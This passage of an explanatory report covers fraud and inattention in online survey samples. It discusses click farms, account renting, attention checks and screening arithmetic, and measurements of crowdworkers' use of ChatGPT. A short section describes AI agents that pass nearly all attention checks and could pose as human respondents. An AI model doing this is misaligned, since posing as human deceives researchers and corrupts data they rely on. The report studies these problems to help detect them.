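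Cuskley and Sulik argue convincingly that a failed check is not evidence of a bot, but less convincingly that Webb and Tangney's low yield was an outlier. Their own benchmark is that about 60 percent of unvetted workers provide acceptable data, but other researchers have had yields close to Webb and Tangney's. In *Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life*, a study from early in the pandemic, only 5 percent of the data collected on Mechanical Turk passed every check. The researchers then found that 19 percent of those who passed were probably outside the United States, which left 79 participants. Together with the 2022 survey that lost almost 90 percent of its data, this suggests that an unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample could be nearly useless even if every respondent was human.

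### Interviews with the people behind the accounts

The most direct evidence about who these respondents were comes from four studies that Jaffe, Moss and colleagues ran between 2018 and 2023 on several platforms, including Mechanical Turk and the survey marketplace Lucid. Their paper, *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* (2026), concluded that most of the bad data came from fraudulent users outside the United States. Litman, a co-author, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such users. But the political scientists who checked internet addresses, and who had no such product to sell, had also found little sign of bots.

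In one study, researchers compared Mechanical Turk workers who had a history of good data with workers who had a history of bad data. They showed both groups pictures of objects, such as an aubergine, that have different names in American and Indian English. Among the workers with bad records, 96 percent gave the Indian names. A simple program that pastes "good study" into every text box could not have done this, because it cannot recognise objects in pictures.

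Their other answers were poor but not random. They chose "yes" more often than "no", whereas a program answering at random would choose each about equally often. They also showed anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's estimate. Respondents who were first asked whether Mount Everest was taller or shorter than a very low figure then guessed a lower height. A program following fixed rules would be unlikely to adjust its guess in this way. Moss and Litman had found the same effect in 2018, and in their study the farmers' guesses were closer to the true height than the comparison group's.

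The researchers then invited people with suspicious records to video interviews. Moss conducted the first one and found several men in a dimly lit room full of computers. None of them spoke enough English for a conversation, so they typed. They had come for the $25 fee. Moss set up another interview the next day and excluded the account from the first, but the same men appeared. A researcher with only the survey data would have counted the two accounts as different Americans.

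CloudResearch later held hundreds of these interviews. Many of the Mechanical Turk workers were in India, Sri Lanka or Bangladesh, and interviewees from other platforms included people in Nigeria, Venezuela, Russia and China. More than one interviewee claimed to live in New York and named the Grand Canyon as a favourite place to visit there. Some worked alone and others belonged to organised operations. One person said openly that several members of the family shared an account.

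Even while sharing their screen with the researchers, some interviewees said in a survey that they had recently bought a home in McMullen, Alabama, a town of 32 people, and had travelled with cruise lines that do not exist. Moss and colleagues trace this habit to the way commercial surveys select people. A soft drink company, for example, wants to hear from people who buy its drinks, so those who answer "no" to the first question are sent away unpaid. People who take surveys for a living learn to say "yes", and online tutorials teach newcomers to do the same. One YouTube channel with 44,000 followers explains how to pose as an American with a rented phone number and as a Black woman with a fake driving licence.

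Workers abroad could also buy or rent an account that a real American had opened. The researchers found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker numbers for sale, and a Reddit guide to renting an account to someone overseas and splitting the income. An identity check at sign-up doesn't prevent this, because the person who passed the check is real but isn't the one answering. The account also keeps its approval rating, so a buyer can start work with a spotless record that somebody else earned.

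This evidence makes it very unlikely that bots produced most of the bad data in these samples, but it does not rule out scripted bots. Only a human can turn up for a video interview, so the interviews could not show whether people or bots ran the accounts that declined. A person might also name the vegetable and solve the CAPTCHA, then use a form-filling program for the rating scales. In 2018 some researchers suspected this mixture and called such respondents "cyborgs". A honeypot catches only programs that fill in every box they find in the page's code.

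Jaffe and colleagues also finished collecting data in 2023, and the mix of respondents may have changed since. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) flagged 11 to 16 percent of Mechanical Turk respondents as automated, and most of them looked more like old-fashioned bots than language model agents. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns of an explosion in bots and says they generate nearly half of all internet traffic. That figure covers traffic to all kinds of websites, so it is poor evidence about surveys.

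### The bleach survey

In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed Americans about how they were using cleaning products during the pandemic. It reported that about 40 percent had done something dangerous to avoid infection and that 4 percent had drunk or gargled bleach or another household cleaner. The figures made headlines around the world.

Litman and colleagues repeated the CDC's survey with quality checks in *Did People Really Drink Bleach to Prevent COVID-19?* (2023). According to Moss, everyone who reported the most dangerous behaviour, such as drinking bleach, had failed the attention checks. When asked to describe what had happened, none of them gave a credible account. Some had misunderstood the question, and others had not been paying attention. The repeat survey shows that bad answers alone can produce a finding of this kind, although it cannot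 establish what each of the CDC's original respondents did.

Rare behaviour is especially easy to exaggerate in this way. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 has drunk bleach but 40 people say "yes" to everything, the measured rate will be 4 percent instead of zero. If the question is about something half the sample has done, the same 40 people raise the result only from 50 to 52 percent. In one panel study that Moss and colleagues cite, 417 of about 2,500 respondents said they had recently bought a home in McMullen, 13 times as many people as live in the town.

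Surveys of values face the same danger when they measure unpopular opinions. Moss and colleagues blame undetected bad data for several widely reported poll results, including one in which a fifth of American millennials called the Holocaust a myth. If a researcher asks whether an act of extreme cruelty is acceptable, almost every sincere respondent will say no, so most of the "yes" answers may come from people who didn't consider the question. A model that condemns the act every time would then appear to miss a minority view, even though its answer matches that of nearly every sincere respondent.

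### Fraud by suppliers

Researchers who buy answers from a commercial panel usually rely on the company to keep out fraudulent respondents, but even an honest company can fail badly at this. An industry group called Case for Quality collected answers from more than 4,000 people on four widely used panels and had to reject 30 to 40 percent for fraud or inattention. Many respondents claimed to have been to the opera in the past month, when the pandemic had closed the major theatres.

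American prosecutors have also accused suppliers of committing the fraud themselves. A federal indictment filed in New Hampshire in April 2025 concerns two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. According to Moss and colleagues, prosecutors allege that the firms deliberately sent surveys meant for Americans to click farms abroad, where people fill in surveys in bulk, and cheated customers out of more than $10 million. Moss and colleagues consider it rare for a panel to take part in such fraud.

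If the allegations are true, the usual safeguards would have done little to protect the firms' customers. Buyers normally rely on the supplier to verify identities, remove duplicate accounts and block suspicious addresses. A dishonest supplier can skip these checks or coach its respondents to pass the buyer's own. The risk is harder to see when a survey marketplace fills a single order from several panels, because the researcher may not know which company recruited which respondent.

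## How well attention checks and respondent screens work

Attention checks come in four common kinds, and each relies on a question whose right answer the researcher knows in advance.

An instructed-response item tells the respondent which option to choose, for example "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'" (Rettig and Blom, 2024). Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale passes one time in five, and someone who ticks "completely disagree" for every item always passes this check.

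An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a longer text. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the idea with a page that seemed to ask about sports. The hidden instruction was to ignore the answer boxes and click on the title instead. In a pen-and-paper version, people had to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. Anyone who skipped the text and ticked some sports failed.

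An impossible-claim item, or bogus item, asks whether the respondent agrees with something that cannot be true, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". A factual trap question, such as "Have you ever visited the International Space Station?", looks more ordinary, but the honest answer is almost certainly "no" for everyone in the sample.

Attention checks and questions about implausible experiences catch different people. A bogus respondent who reads carefully can easily follow an instruction, and most of those that Kennedy and colleagues identified had passed an attention check. But the same person may well claim to have visited the space station, because they habitually say "yes" to qualify for surveys.

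### Screening arithmetic

Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and 100 of them are careless. The researcher uses a check that catches 60 percent of careless people (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 percent of attentive people (its false-positive rate). The check flags 60 careless people and 45 attentive ones, or 10.5 percent of the sample. Of those 105 people, 57 percent are careless, a share called the check's predictive value. Removing them leaves 895 people, 40 of whom are careless, so carelessness falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent.

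The failure rate of 10.5 percent happens to be close to the true rate of carelessness, even though the check misclassified 85 people. It failed 45 attentive people and passed 40 careless ones.

If p is the share of careless people, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

predictive value = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

careless share of those kept = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

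How well an attention check works depends on how many people in the sample are careless. Suppose a check flags 60 percent of careless respondents and 5 percent of attentive ones. In a sample of 1,000 people, if 2 percent are careless, it flags 12 careless people and 49 attentive ones, so four in five exclusions are mistakes. If 40 percent are careless, 89 percent of the exclusions are correct, but 22 percent of the people who remain are careless.

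A second check helps, but the result depends on the rule for combining the two. The table assumes that both checks have the error rates above and that people of either type who fail one are no more likely to fail the other.

| Exclude people who | Careless people caught (of 100) | Attentive people lost (of 900) | Careless share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the only check | 60 | 45 | 4.5% |
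| Fail either of two checks | 84 | 88 | 1.9% |
| Fail both checks | 36 | 2 | 6.7% |

Attention checks are not fully independent of one another. For example, a person who ticks "completely disagree" throughout will pass every check that asks for that answer. In 2014, the political scientist Adam Berinsky and his colleagues recommended using several checks, arguing that attention is a matter of degree and that a single question measures it poorly.

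Researchers seldom know a check's sensitivity or false-positive rate because they cannot see who was really careless. Li (2022) notes that earlier studies lacked this information and had to judge checks by indirect signs. The polling company Morning Consult points out that no failure rate is correct in itself, since a hard check flags good respondents and an easy one misses bad ones. It therefore ran an experiment with a well-known result and tested whether people who passed each check reproduced that result better than people who failed it.

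### Do the right people fail?

Oppenheimer and colleagues had used the same approach. They asked 213 people at New York University how much they would pay for a can of soda that a friend offered to fetch on a hot beach. Some read that the soda came from a fancy resort and others that it came from a run-down grocery store, a change in wording that normally affects the price people offer. It made no detectable difference in the whole sample. After the researchers excluded the 46 percent who failed the check, the remaining participants offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered an average of $2.43 and $3.05, but their answers varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

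The soda result is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the two groups' reactions to the wording was not statistically significant. A personality questionnaire provided better evidence. The correlation between items worded in opposite directions was −0.57 among people who passed the check and −0.28 among those who failed, a significant difference. Both groups rated their own motivation equally highly, so asking people whether they were trying would not have separated them.

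Many people who fail an attention check can give usable answers if they get another try. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues put the check at the start and made people repeat it until they passed. Of 144 people, 50 failed at first, and 35 of those passed on the second attempt. These 50 then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. Dropping them would have removed about a third of a usable sample.

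A gentler reminder made little difference in a large American election survey. Political scientists found respondents who had supported both raising and cutting spending on the police, and asked some of them whether they had meant to. A few pages later, 33 percent of those who were asked also supported both unrestricted abortion and a total ban, compared with 35 percent of those who were not. The survey company had already removed the worst respondents, so those who remained may have been harder to influence than Oppenheimer's students. Even after this screening, between 4 and 6 percent of respondents gave such a contradictory pair of answers across several years of the survey.

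Practice also affects who passes. In 2013 and 2014, two psychologists gave the same online surveys to Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records and to university students. On a version of the sports check, 95 percent of the workers passed, compared with 39 percent of the students. The psychologists suspected that workers had seen it before, so they wrote a new check about personality traits, which 96 percent of the workers and 26 percent of the students passed. Both checks contained a conspicuous block of text and a box to type in. The third check was a brief instruction, placed in the introduction to some routine background questions, to mark the first two options in the next question. Only 26 percent of the workers and 2 percent of the students passed it.

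The workers seem to have been more attentive than the students, since the wording of the soda question also affected them more. But their pass rate fell by 70 points when the check no longer looked like a check. Part of that fall is probably because the new check was harder, as many careful people skip a line that introduces questions about their background. Even so, the high pass rates on the conspicuous checks are weak evidence of how closely workers read everything else.

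By 2024, ordinary checks were not enough to make Mechanical Turk data reliable. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Connect and Prolific, most pairs correlated negatively, as they should. Among 400 Mechanical Turk workers, 26 of the 27 pairs correlated positively, because so many people gave similar answers to everything. Kay then removed anyone who averaged less than two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed-response items. This removed 47 percent of the sample, but 18 pairs still correlated positively.

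Kay repeated the exercise with 600 workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95 percent. The same screens removed 61 percent of them. Seven pairs remained positively correlated, and only one, about being a Democrat or a Republican, became clearly negative. This can happen when screens miss many careless respondents. If 70 percent of a sample is careless, a check that catches 60 percent of careless respondents and wrongly flags 5 percent of attentive ones removes 43.5 percent of the sample, and about half of those left are still careless.

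### Attentive people who fail

Some people fail a check because they thought about the item. Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people to talk through their answers to impossible-claim items and found that they occasionally had valid reasons for the "wrong" answer. Someone might agree that they are paid every two weeks by leprechauns because they are indeed paid every two weeks. According to CloudResearch, others agreed with an item about "parabanjology", an invented subject, because it sounded interesting and they did not want to rule it out. How often this happened varied greatly by item, and items that researchers had developed as checks worked better than improvised ones. CloudResearch recommends replacing impossible-claim items with instructed-response items, which leave less to interpret.

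Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate by giving the same checks to people who are very unlikely to be fraudulent. The American survey company SSRS did this with its own panel, which it recruits by random sampling, and each check flagged at most 1 percent of the panel. In an opt-in sample that took the same survey, nearly 9 percent failed at least two checks, and about 7 percent claimed to be receiving workers' compensation, Social Security and food assistance simultaneously, which almost no American adult does. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent instead of 5, the predictive value in the earlier example rises from 57 to 87 percent. However, panel members may be more patient than genuine people in an opt-in sample, and SSRS set the cutoffs for two of the checks so that they would flag about 1 percent of the panel.

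SSRS also trained an algorithm on the panel's answers to recognise unusual combinations of answers, then removed opt-in respondents whose combinations were more unusual than 99 percent of the panel's. This reduced the share claiming all three benefits to about 3 percent. Training the algorithm on the opt-in sample worked much less well, because bad answers are not unusual in a sample that contains enough of them. SSRS sells access to its panel, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any method that looks for outliers.

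### Pew's test of three screens

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. In November 2024, shortly after the presidential election, 11,114 American adults from Cint's marketplace took the survey. Mercer let everyone finish, and could therefore work out whom each screen would have removed and what the remaining data would have looked like.

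The first screen was a set of four trap questions. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist, and 9 percent said they had received payments from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8 percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, though only two such ships were ever built. Mercer counted anyone who said "yes" to any of these as bogus, which left 9,151 people.

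The second was Sentry, a commercial system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. Before a survey begins, respondents answer a few short questions that tend to expose inattention and automatic agreement, and Sentry checks their device, location and browser. Only 5,745 people passed. Of those who failed, 70 percent had given a poor answer to an open-ended question, and 7 percent had failed a check for fraudulent behaviour.

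For the third screen, Pew asked people for their names and home addresses and looked them up in a commercial database of American voters. Forty-nine percent agreed, and 73 percent of those matched a record, leaving 3,977 people.

Mercer could not calculate any screen's sensitivity or false-positive rate because nobody knew which respondents were bogus. Instead, he looked for three signs of bad data among the people each screen kept. The first was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. The second was giving an irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answer to an open-ended question. The third was the order effect, the tendency of inattentive people to pick options near the top of a list. In a question about undocumented immigrants, 43 percent chose "They should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" when it was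 the first option and 34 percent when it was the second, an order effect of 9 points.

| | No screen | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| "Yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions (%) | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Bad open-ended answer (%) | 12 | 7 | 5 | about 12 |
| Order effect, immigration question (points) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Average order effect, 13 questions (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

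Voter matching made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. Only 3 percent of the people who refused to give their names and addresses said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. The order effect on the immigration question was only 2 points among those who refused. Honest people often guard their privacy, and many others are not registered to vote. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a voter record, possibly somebody else's. Among adults under 30, matching raised the share who said "yes" to nearly everything from 10 to 25 percent.

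Four free trap questions and Sentry, a commercial system, improved the data by similar amounts, but Sentry removed more than twice as many people. Each had an advantage on one measure, because trap questions catch people who say "yes" too often and Sentry includes an open-ended question of its own. The order effect is a fairer comparison because neither screen tests for it directly. A rough calculation from the published averages, ignoring the survey weights, gives an order effect of about 25 points among people the trap questions removed and about 10 points among those Sentry removed. Sentry therefore probably turned away many more people who were answering properly.

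Neither screen eliminated the problem. After screening with trap questions, order still shifted answers by 3 points on average and by 5 points among Hispanic respondents. Some order effect is likely even in an honest sample, because attentive people sometimes lapse.

### Bias from dropping people

Screening made the election estimate less accurate. Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48 percent each in Mercer's unscreened sample, but Trump had won the election by about 2 points. Harris led by 3 points after the trap questions, by 6 after Sentry and by 7 after voter matching. The genuine respondents favoured Harris more than the electorate did, and the bogus respondents' preference for Trump had masked this. People who said "yes" to almost everything preferred him by 30 points.

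These respondents do not seem loyal to one party. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, people with the same habit claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer suspects that they name whoever won. Errors can offset each other in a similar way in a survey of values. If careless people approve of everything and the genuine volunteers are stricter than the public, removing the careless people will move the average further from what the public thinks, even though the remaining answers are more trustworthy.

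Keeping inattentive respondents is no safer than excluding them. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* found that ignoring inattention gives a distorted picture of political attitudes. It also found that young and less educated people failed instructed-response items more often, so excluding those who fail can leave these groups underrepresented. Weighting can restore each group's share of the sample, but only by using the members who passed to represent those who failed.

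It is hard to tell how much of this pattern is real. In Mercer's survey, people who said they were Hispanic failed the trap questions 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents, and people who said they were under 30 also failed unusually often. Mercer attributes this mainly to bogus respondents who lie about who they are. If he is right, dropping them makes the data on these groups more accurate rather than removing real members. Researchers would need verified ages and ethnicities to check this, and opt-in samples rarely provide them.

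Attention checks pose a further risk in experiments when they come after the part that differs between groups. Suppose researchers want to know whether a longer description makes people judge an act more harshly. They randomly assign 1,000 people to read a long version and 1,000 to read a short one. In each group, 700 people are patient, and 60 percent of them condemn the act. The other 300 are impatient, and only 20 percent condemn it. Length doesn't affect anyone's judgement, so 48 percent of each group condemn the act.

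Now the researchers drop everyone who fails a check placed after the description. Of the impatient people, 240 fail after reading the long version, but only 30 after the short one. Among those left, 57 percent of the long-version group condemn the act, compared with 49 percent of the short-version group. Dropping people produced the entire 8-point difference. The political scientists Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson warned against this practice in 2019. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and dropping people for something the assignment influenced can undo that.

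Putting the check before the random assignment solves this problem, but it may make people wary. SurveyEngine's *The science of attention checks* cites evidence that the trick in an instructional manipulation check can make people suspect there is more to a survey than is apparent, and so answer complex reasoning tasks more systematically. It recommends impossible-claim items instead.

Attention checks don't seem to change how people answer the ordinary survey questions that follow. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate*, put an instructional manipulation check either before or after questions whose answers are known to depend on context. The context effects were the same size either way, and the experiments were large enough that they would probably have detected a fairly small change. An early check therefore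 seems safe before simple ratings of everyday acts. However, a dilemma that takes several steps of reasoning, such as the trolley problem, is closer to the tasks where checks did change people's answers.

SurveyEngine also reports an objection from Berinsky and colleagues that people are inattentive in real life, so an experiment on attentive respondents alone will exaggerate a message's effect on the public. The objection matters less for a human reference, which is meant to record what people think when they consider the question.

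### What a passed check means now

All these checks were designed to catch people who do not read the questions. A language model processes every word and follows simple instructions well. An AI agent that the political scientist Sean Westwood tested in 2025 passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. Suppose a sample of 1,000 respondents contains 850 attentive people, 100 careless people and 50 such agents. The check from the first example removes about 43 of the attentive people, 60 of the careless people and almost none of the agents. Total contamination falls from 15 to 10 percent, but the agents' share of the sample rises from 5 to 5.6 percent, and they now give more than half of the bad answers.

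Trap questions are unlikely to work much better, since a model answering as an ordinary American would probably not claim to have been to space. Mercer's results cannot settle this, because his survey dates from 2024 and only 1 percent of the open-ended answers looked AI-written, though he notes that subtler ones may have gone undetected.

Asking respondents directly whether they are a large language model doesn't help either. When Kay did this, 37 percent of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample said "yes", and another 27 percent answered "English", apparently thinking the question was about which language they spoke. These were probably people who had misunderstood the question or said "yes" out of habit. A capable agent instructed to pass as human would have said "no", as every respondent on Connect did.

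A person who uses a chatbot can also pass an attention check without its help. They may read each page carefully, tick "completely disagree" when told to, and then paste the one question that requires a paragraph into ChatGPT. The check correctly shows that they were paying attention, but it cannot show whether they wrote that paragraph themselves.

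## How often crowdworkers use language models

Published estimates of language model use among crowdworkers range from zero to 84 percent. One of the lowest, 1 percent, is a share of everything several hundred Prolific workers took part in over three years, while the highest is a share of the people who answered one short survey on Mechanical Turk. Researchers began measuring this use in mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, with a task that language models do very well.

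### Summarising medical abstracts

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task came from an older study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, which needed summaries written by humans. That study also provided summaries from before ChatGPT. In June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 new summaries, of which 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

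Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on these texts. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier, mainly on 128 of the old human summaries and 320 written by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99 percent of summaries held back from training, and 97 percent when the abstracts were not in the training data either.

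The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written, so the result depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 50 percent it flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent), and at a cutoff of 98 percent it flagged 15 (33 percent). The range of 33 to 46 percent that people often quote reflects only the choice of cutoff and leaves out sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 31 to 61 percent at the lower cutoff and from 20 to 45 percent at the higher one.

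The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Forty-one summaries contained pasted text, but this is weak evidence of language model use because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract itself. Thirteen of the 41 are stronger evidence because they shared almost no wording with the abstract, and the classifier had flagged ten of these at the strict cutoff. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed from start to finish, but five is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45 percent of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

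A month later a larger team, including two Prolific employees, ran the same task on Prolific. In Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2025, the classifier flagged 33 percent of just over 160 summaries. The workers had received no instructions about AI. The team then corrected for the classifier's mistakes. If it flags a share q of all texts, catches a share s of the machine-written ones, and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then

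true share = (q − f) / (s − f).

The correction raised the estimate from 33.3 to 35.4 percent. It depends on error rates that the team measured on its training data, and these may not apply to new workers if they write differently from those in the older study. The classifier flagged 9 percent of workers who had pasted nothing, though some of them may have retyped a summary from another window. If all of these flags were mistakes, and the classifier wrongly flagged everyone else's own writing at the same rate while catching every machine-written text, the true share would be about 27 percent.

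### Asking workers not to use a model

The same team then tested whether researchers could prevent model use. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw no request to avoid models, some read a line asking them to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and some read an instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning about monitoring. Within each of these groups, some could copy the abstract, some saw it only as an image, and some could not copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of model use in each version.

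| Estimated model use (%) | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| "In your own words" | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Language model use fell by nearly half only when the team combined the explicit ban with an obstacle. Each version had about 80 workers, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The polite request had no detectable effect on the classifier's estimates.

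The team also asked workers after the task whether they had used ChatGPT, and looked for near-certain signs of it, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray words from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text. Among workers given the version with no request and no obstacle, 15.8 percent admitted using ChatGPT and 10.9 percent left one of these signs, compared with the classifier's estimate of 27.6 percent.

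On its own, the explicit ban seems to have reduced admissions of ChatGPT use more than use itself. Admissions fell from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate of use barely changed. Across all nine versions, only 11 of the 31 workers who left a near-certain sign of use admitted using ChatGPT.

Preventing model use also made the summaries worse by one measure, because workers who had read the ban kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept 40 percent of those terms, compared with 31 percent for those it labelled as human. The machine-written summaries also resembled one another more closely. That may be acceptable to a researcher who only needs good summaries, but a researcher studying values also needs to capture the variety among people.

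### What workers say about their own use

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific participants whether they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34 percent said they did. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a quarter used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often. Users most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when the instructions were unclear. Those who never used it tended to say that doing so would be cheating or harm the research.

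The 34 percent includes people who had an opinion and wanted help expressing it. A researcher studying values might accept some of those answers. The survey measured habitual use, so it cannot show how many answers in a given dataset came from a model.

Reported use was higher among some groups, including newcomers to Prolific, men, Black participants, Republicans and people with a college degree. If these differences are real, a comparison of Republicans' and Democrats' moral views could partly reflect how often each group used a chatbot.

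Zhang, Xu and Alvero also took open-ended answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT and compared them with language models' answers to similar questions. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language when they described Black Americans, Democrats or Republicans. The researchers generated the model text themselves, so the comparison does not measure how far real participants' AI use has changed survey data, but it suggests the likely direction of the change. For example, if someone who despises the other party has a chatbot describe that party's voters, the researcher may record a mild opinion that the respondent does not hold.

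Self-reported use also differs by platform. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on the crowdwork sites Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Mechanical Turk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on the other two sites, and reported use did not change between the surveys.

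### Chat histories matched to survey records

Self-reports depend on honesty and memory, and classifiers make mistakes. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, largely avoided these problems by looking at what workers had asked ChatGPT while taking part in studies. An earlier project had collected the ChatGPT histories of 767 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. In summer 2026 the researchers asked these workers for their Prolific records too, and 425 agreed. The invitation did not mention the chat histories, so workers had little reason to see the request as a check on AI use.

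The researchers checked each submission (one worker's entry in one study) for ChatGPT messages sent between its start and finish. They excluded submissions that lasted more than two hours or fell outside the period covered by the worker's chat history. This left 712,930 submissions by 408 workers, made between December 2022 and February 2026 in more than 127,000 studies.

Workers messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of these submissions (1.76 percent). Many of the messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each exchange and judge whether ChatGPT had supplied, or materially added to, something the study asked for. Correcting or translating an answer whose substance the worker had already written did not count. By this definition, 7,100 submissions were AI-assisted (1.00 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 1.32).

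Labelling errors cannot have changed this result much. The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Even if every overlapping submission had been assisted, the rate would have been only 1.76 percent.

Of the 408 workers, 68.4 percent had used ChatGPT for help on at least one submission, but only 13.5 percent had done so on 2 percent or more of their submissions. Both figures are compatible with an overall rate of 1 percent because these workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who used ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand would have an 83 percent chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions.

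The 21 heaviest users, the top 5 percent, made 64.1 percent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40 percent. The published figures imply that these 21 people made roughly 80,000 submissions in total and visibly used ChatGPT on 5 to 6 percent of them.

Workers who used ChatGPT also tended to use it for only part of a study. In 40 percent of assisted submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29 percent of the time the worker spent on the study. ChatGPT therefore probably produced well below 1 percent of individual answers.

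The rate showed no detectable trend over more than three years, even though the models improved greatly. Heavier users of ChatGPT were more likely to use it in studies, as they had been in the summarising experiments. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid submissions. Workers who took part in more studies per day were no more likely to use it in any given study.

### Which answers workers handed over

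Workers used ChatGPT to supply content for subjective answers, such as attitudes, preferences or evaluations, in 55.1 percent of assisted submissions. They used it for help with knowledge or reasoning in 52.2 percent and with creative writing in 11.9 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a worker could ask for several kinds of help in one submission.

Ratings and other bounded responses appeared in 52.6 percent of assisted submissions, and free text in 57.5 percent. Prolific's check for AI-written text covers only free text. Sehgal and colleagues did not publish a separate rate for opinion surveys. If most Prolific studies ask for opinions, opinions will make up a large share of assisted answers even when workers seldom ask ChatGPT for them.

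Researchers paid for almost all of the assisted submissions. Among submissions that they approved or rejected, they approved 99.6 percent of the assisted ones and 99.7 percent of the others. The team confirmed 61 assisted submissions in studies whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. One worker withdrew, and the other 60 were paid.

The payment figures are weaker evidence that researchers failed to detect AI text than they may seem. Prolific automatically approves work that nobody has reviewed and lets researchers reject work only on narrow grounds. Researchers rejected about three submissions in a thousand whatever the worker had done, so they would probably have approved all 60 by chance alone. Some researchers may have noticed the AI text, paid for it and dropped it from their analysis. The figures do show that workers who broke the rules ran almost no risk of losing their pay.

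### Direct questions and the list experiment

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026 without selecting them for AI use. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3 percent said yes.

The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without the researcher knowing who did. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "my most recent study asked about politics", and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same three plus the statement about using AI. If the first group reports an average of 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, an estimated 14 percent have used AI. In the actual experiment, each person answered two such lists, only one of which included the AI statement. The estimate was 14.2 percent, with a confidence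 interval from 9.7 to 18.7, and did not differ significantly from the result of asking directly.

These figures are lower than the chat histories suggest. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68 percent of weekly users have had its help in a study, then at least 43 percent of all workers should have answered yes. The workers who donated their histories may differ from the others, for example by having longer records. But forgetting seems a more plausible explanation for most of the gap than embarrassment, because the list experiment protected people from exposure and still gave a low figure. Someone who consulted ChatGPT twice in 1,700 studies may not remember it, or may not think of it as having helped.

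### What the chat histories leave out

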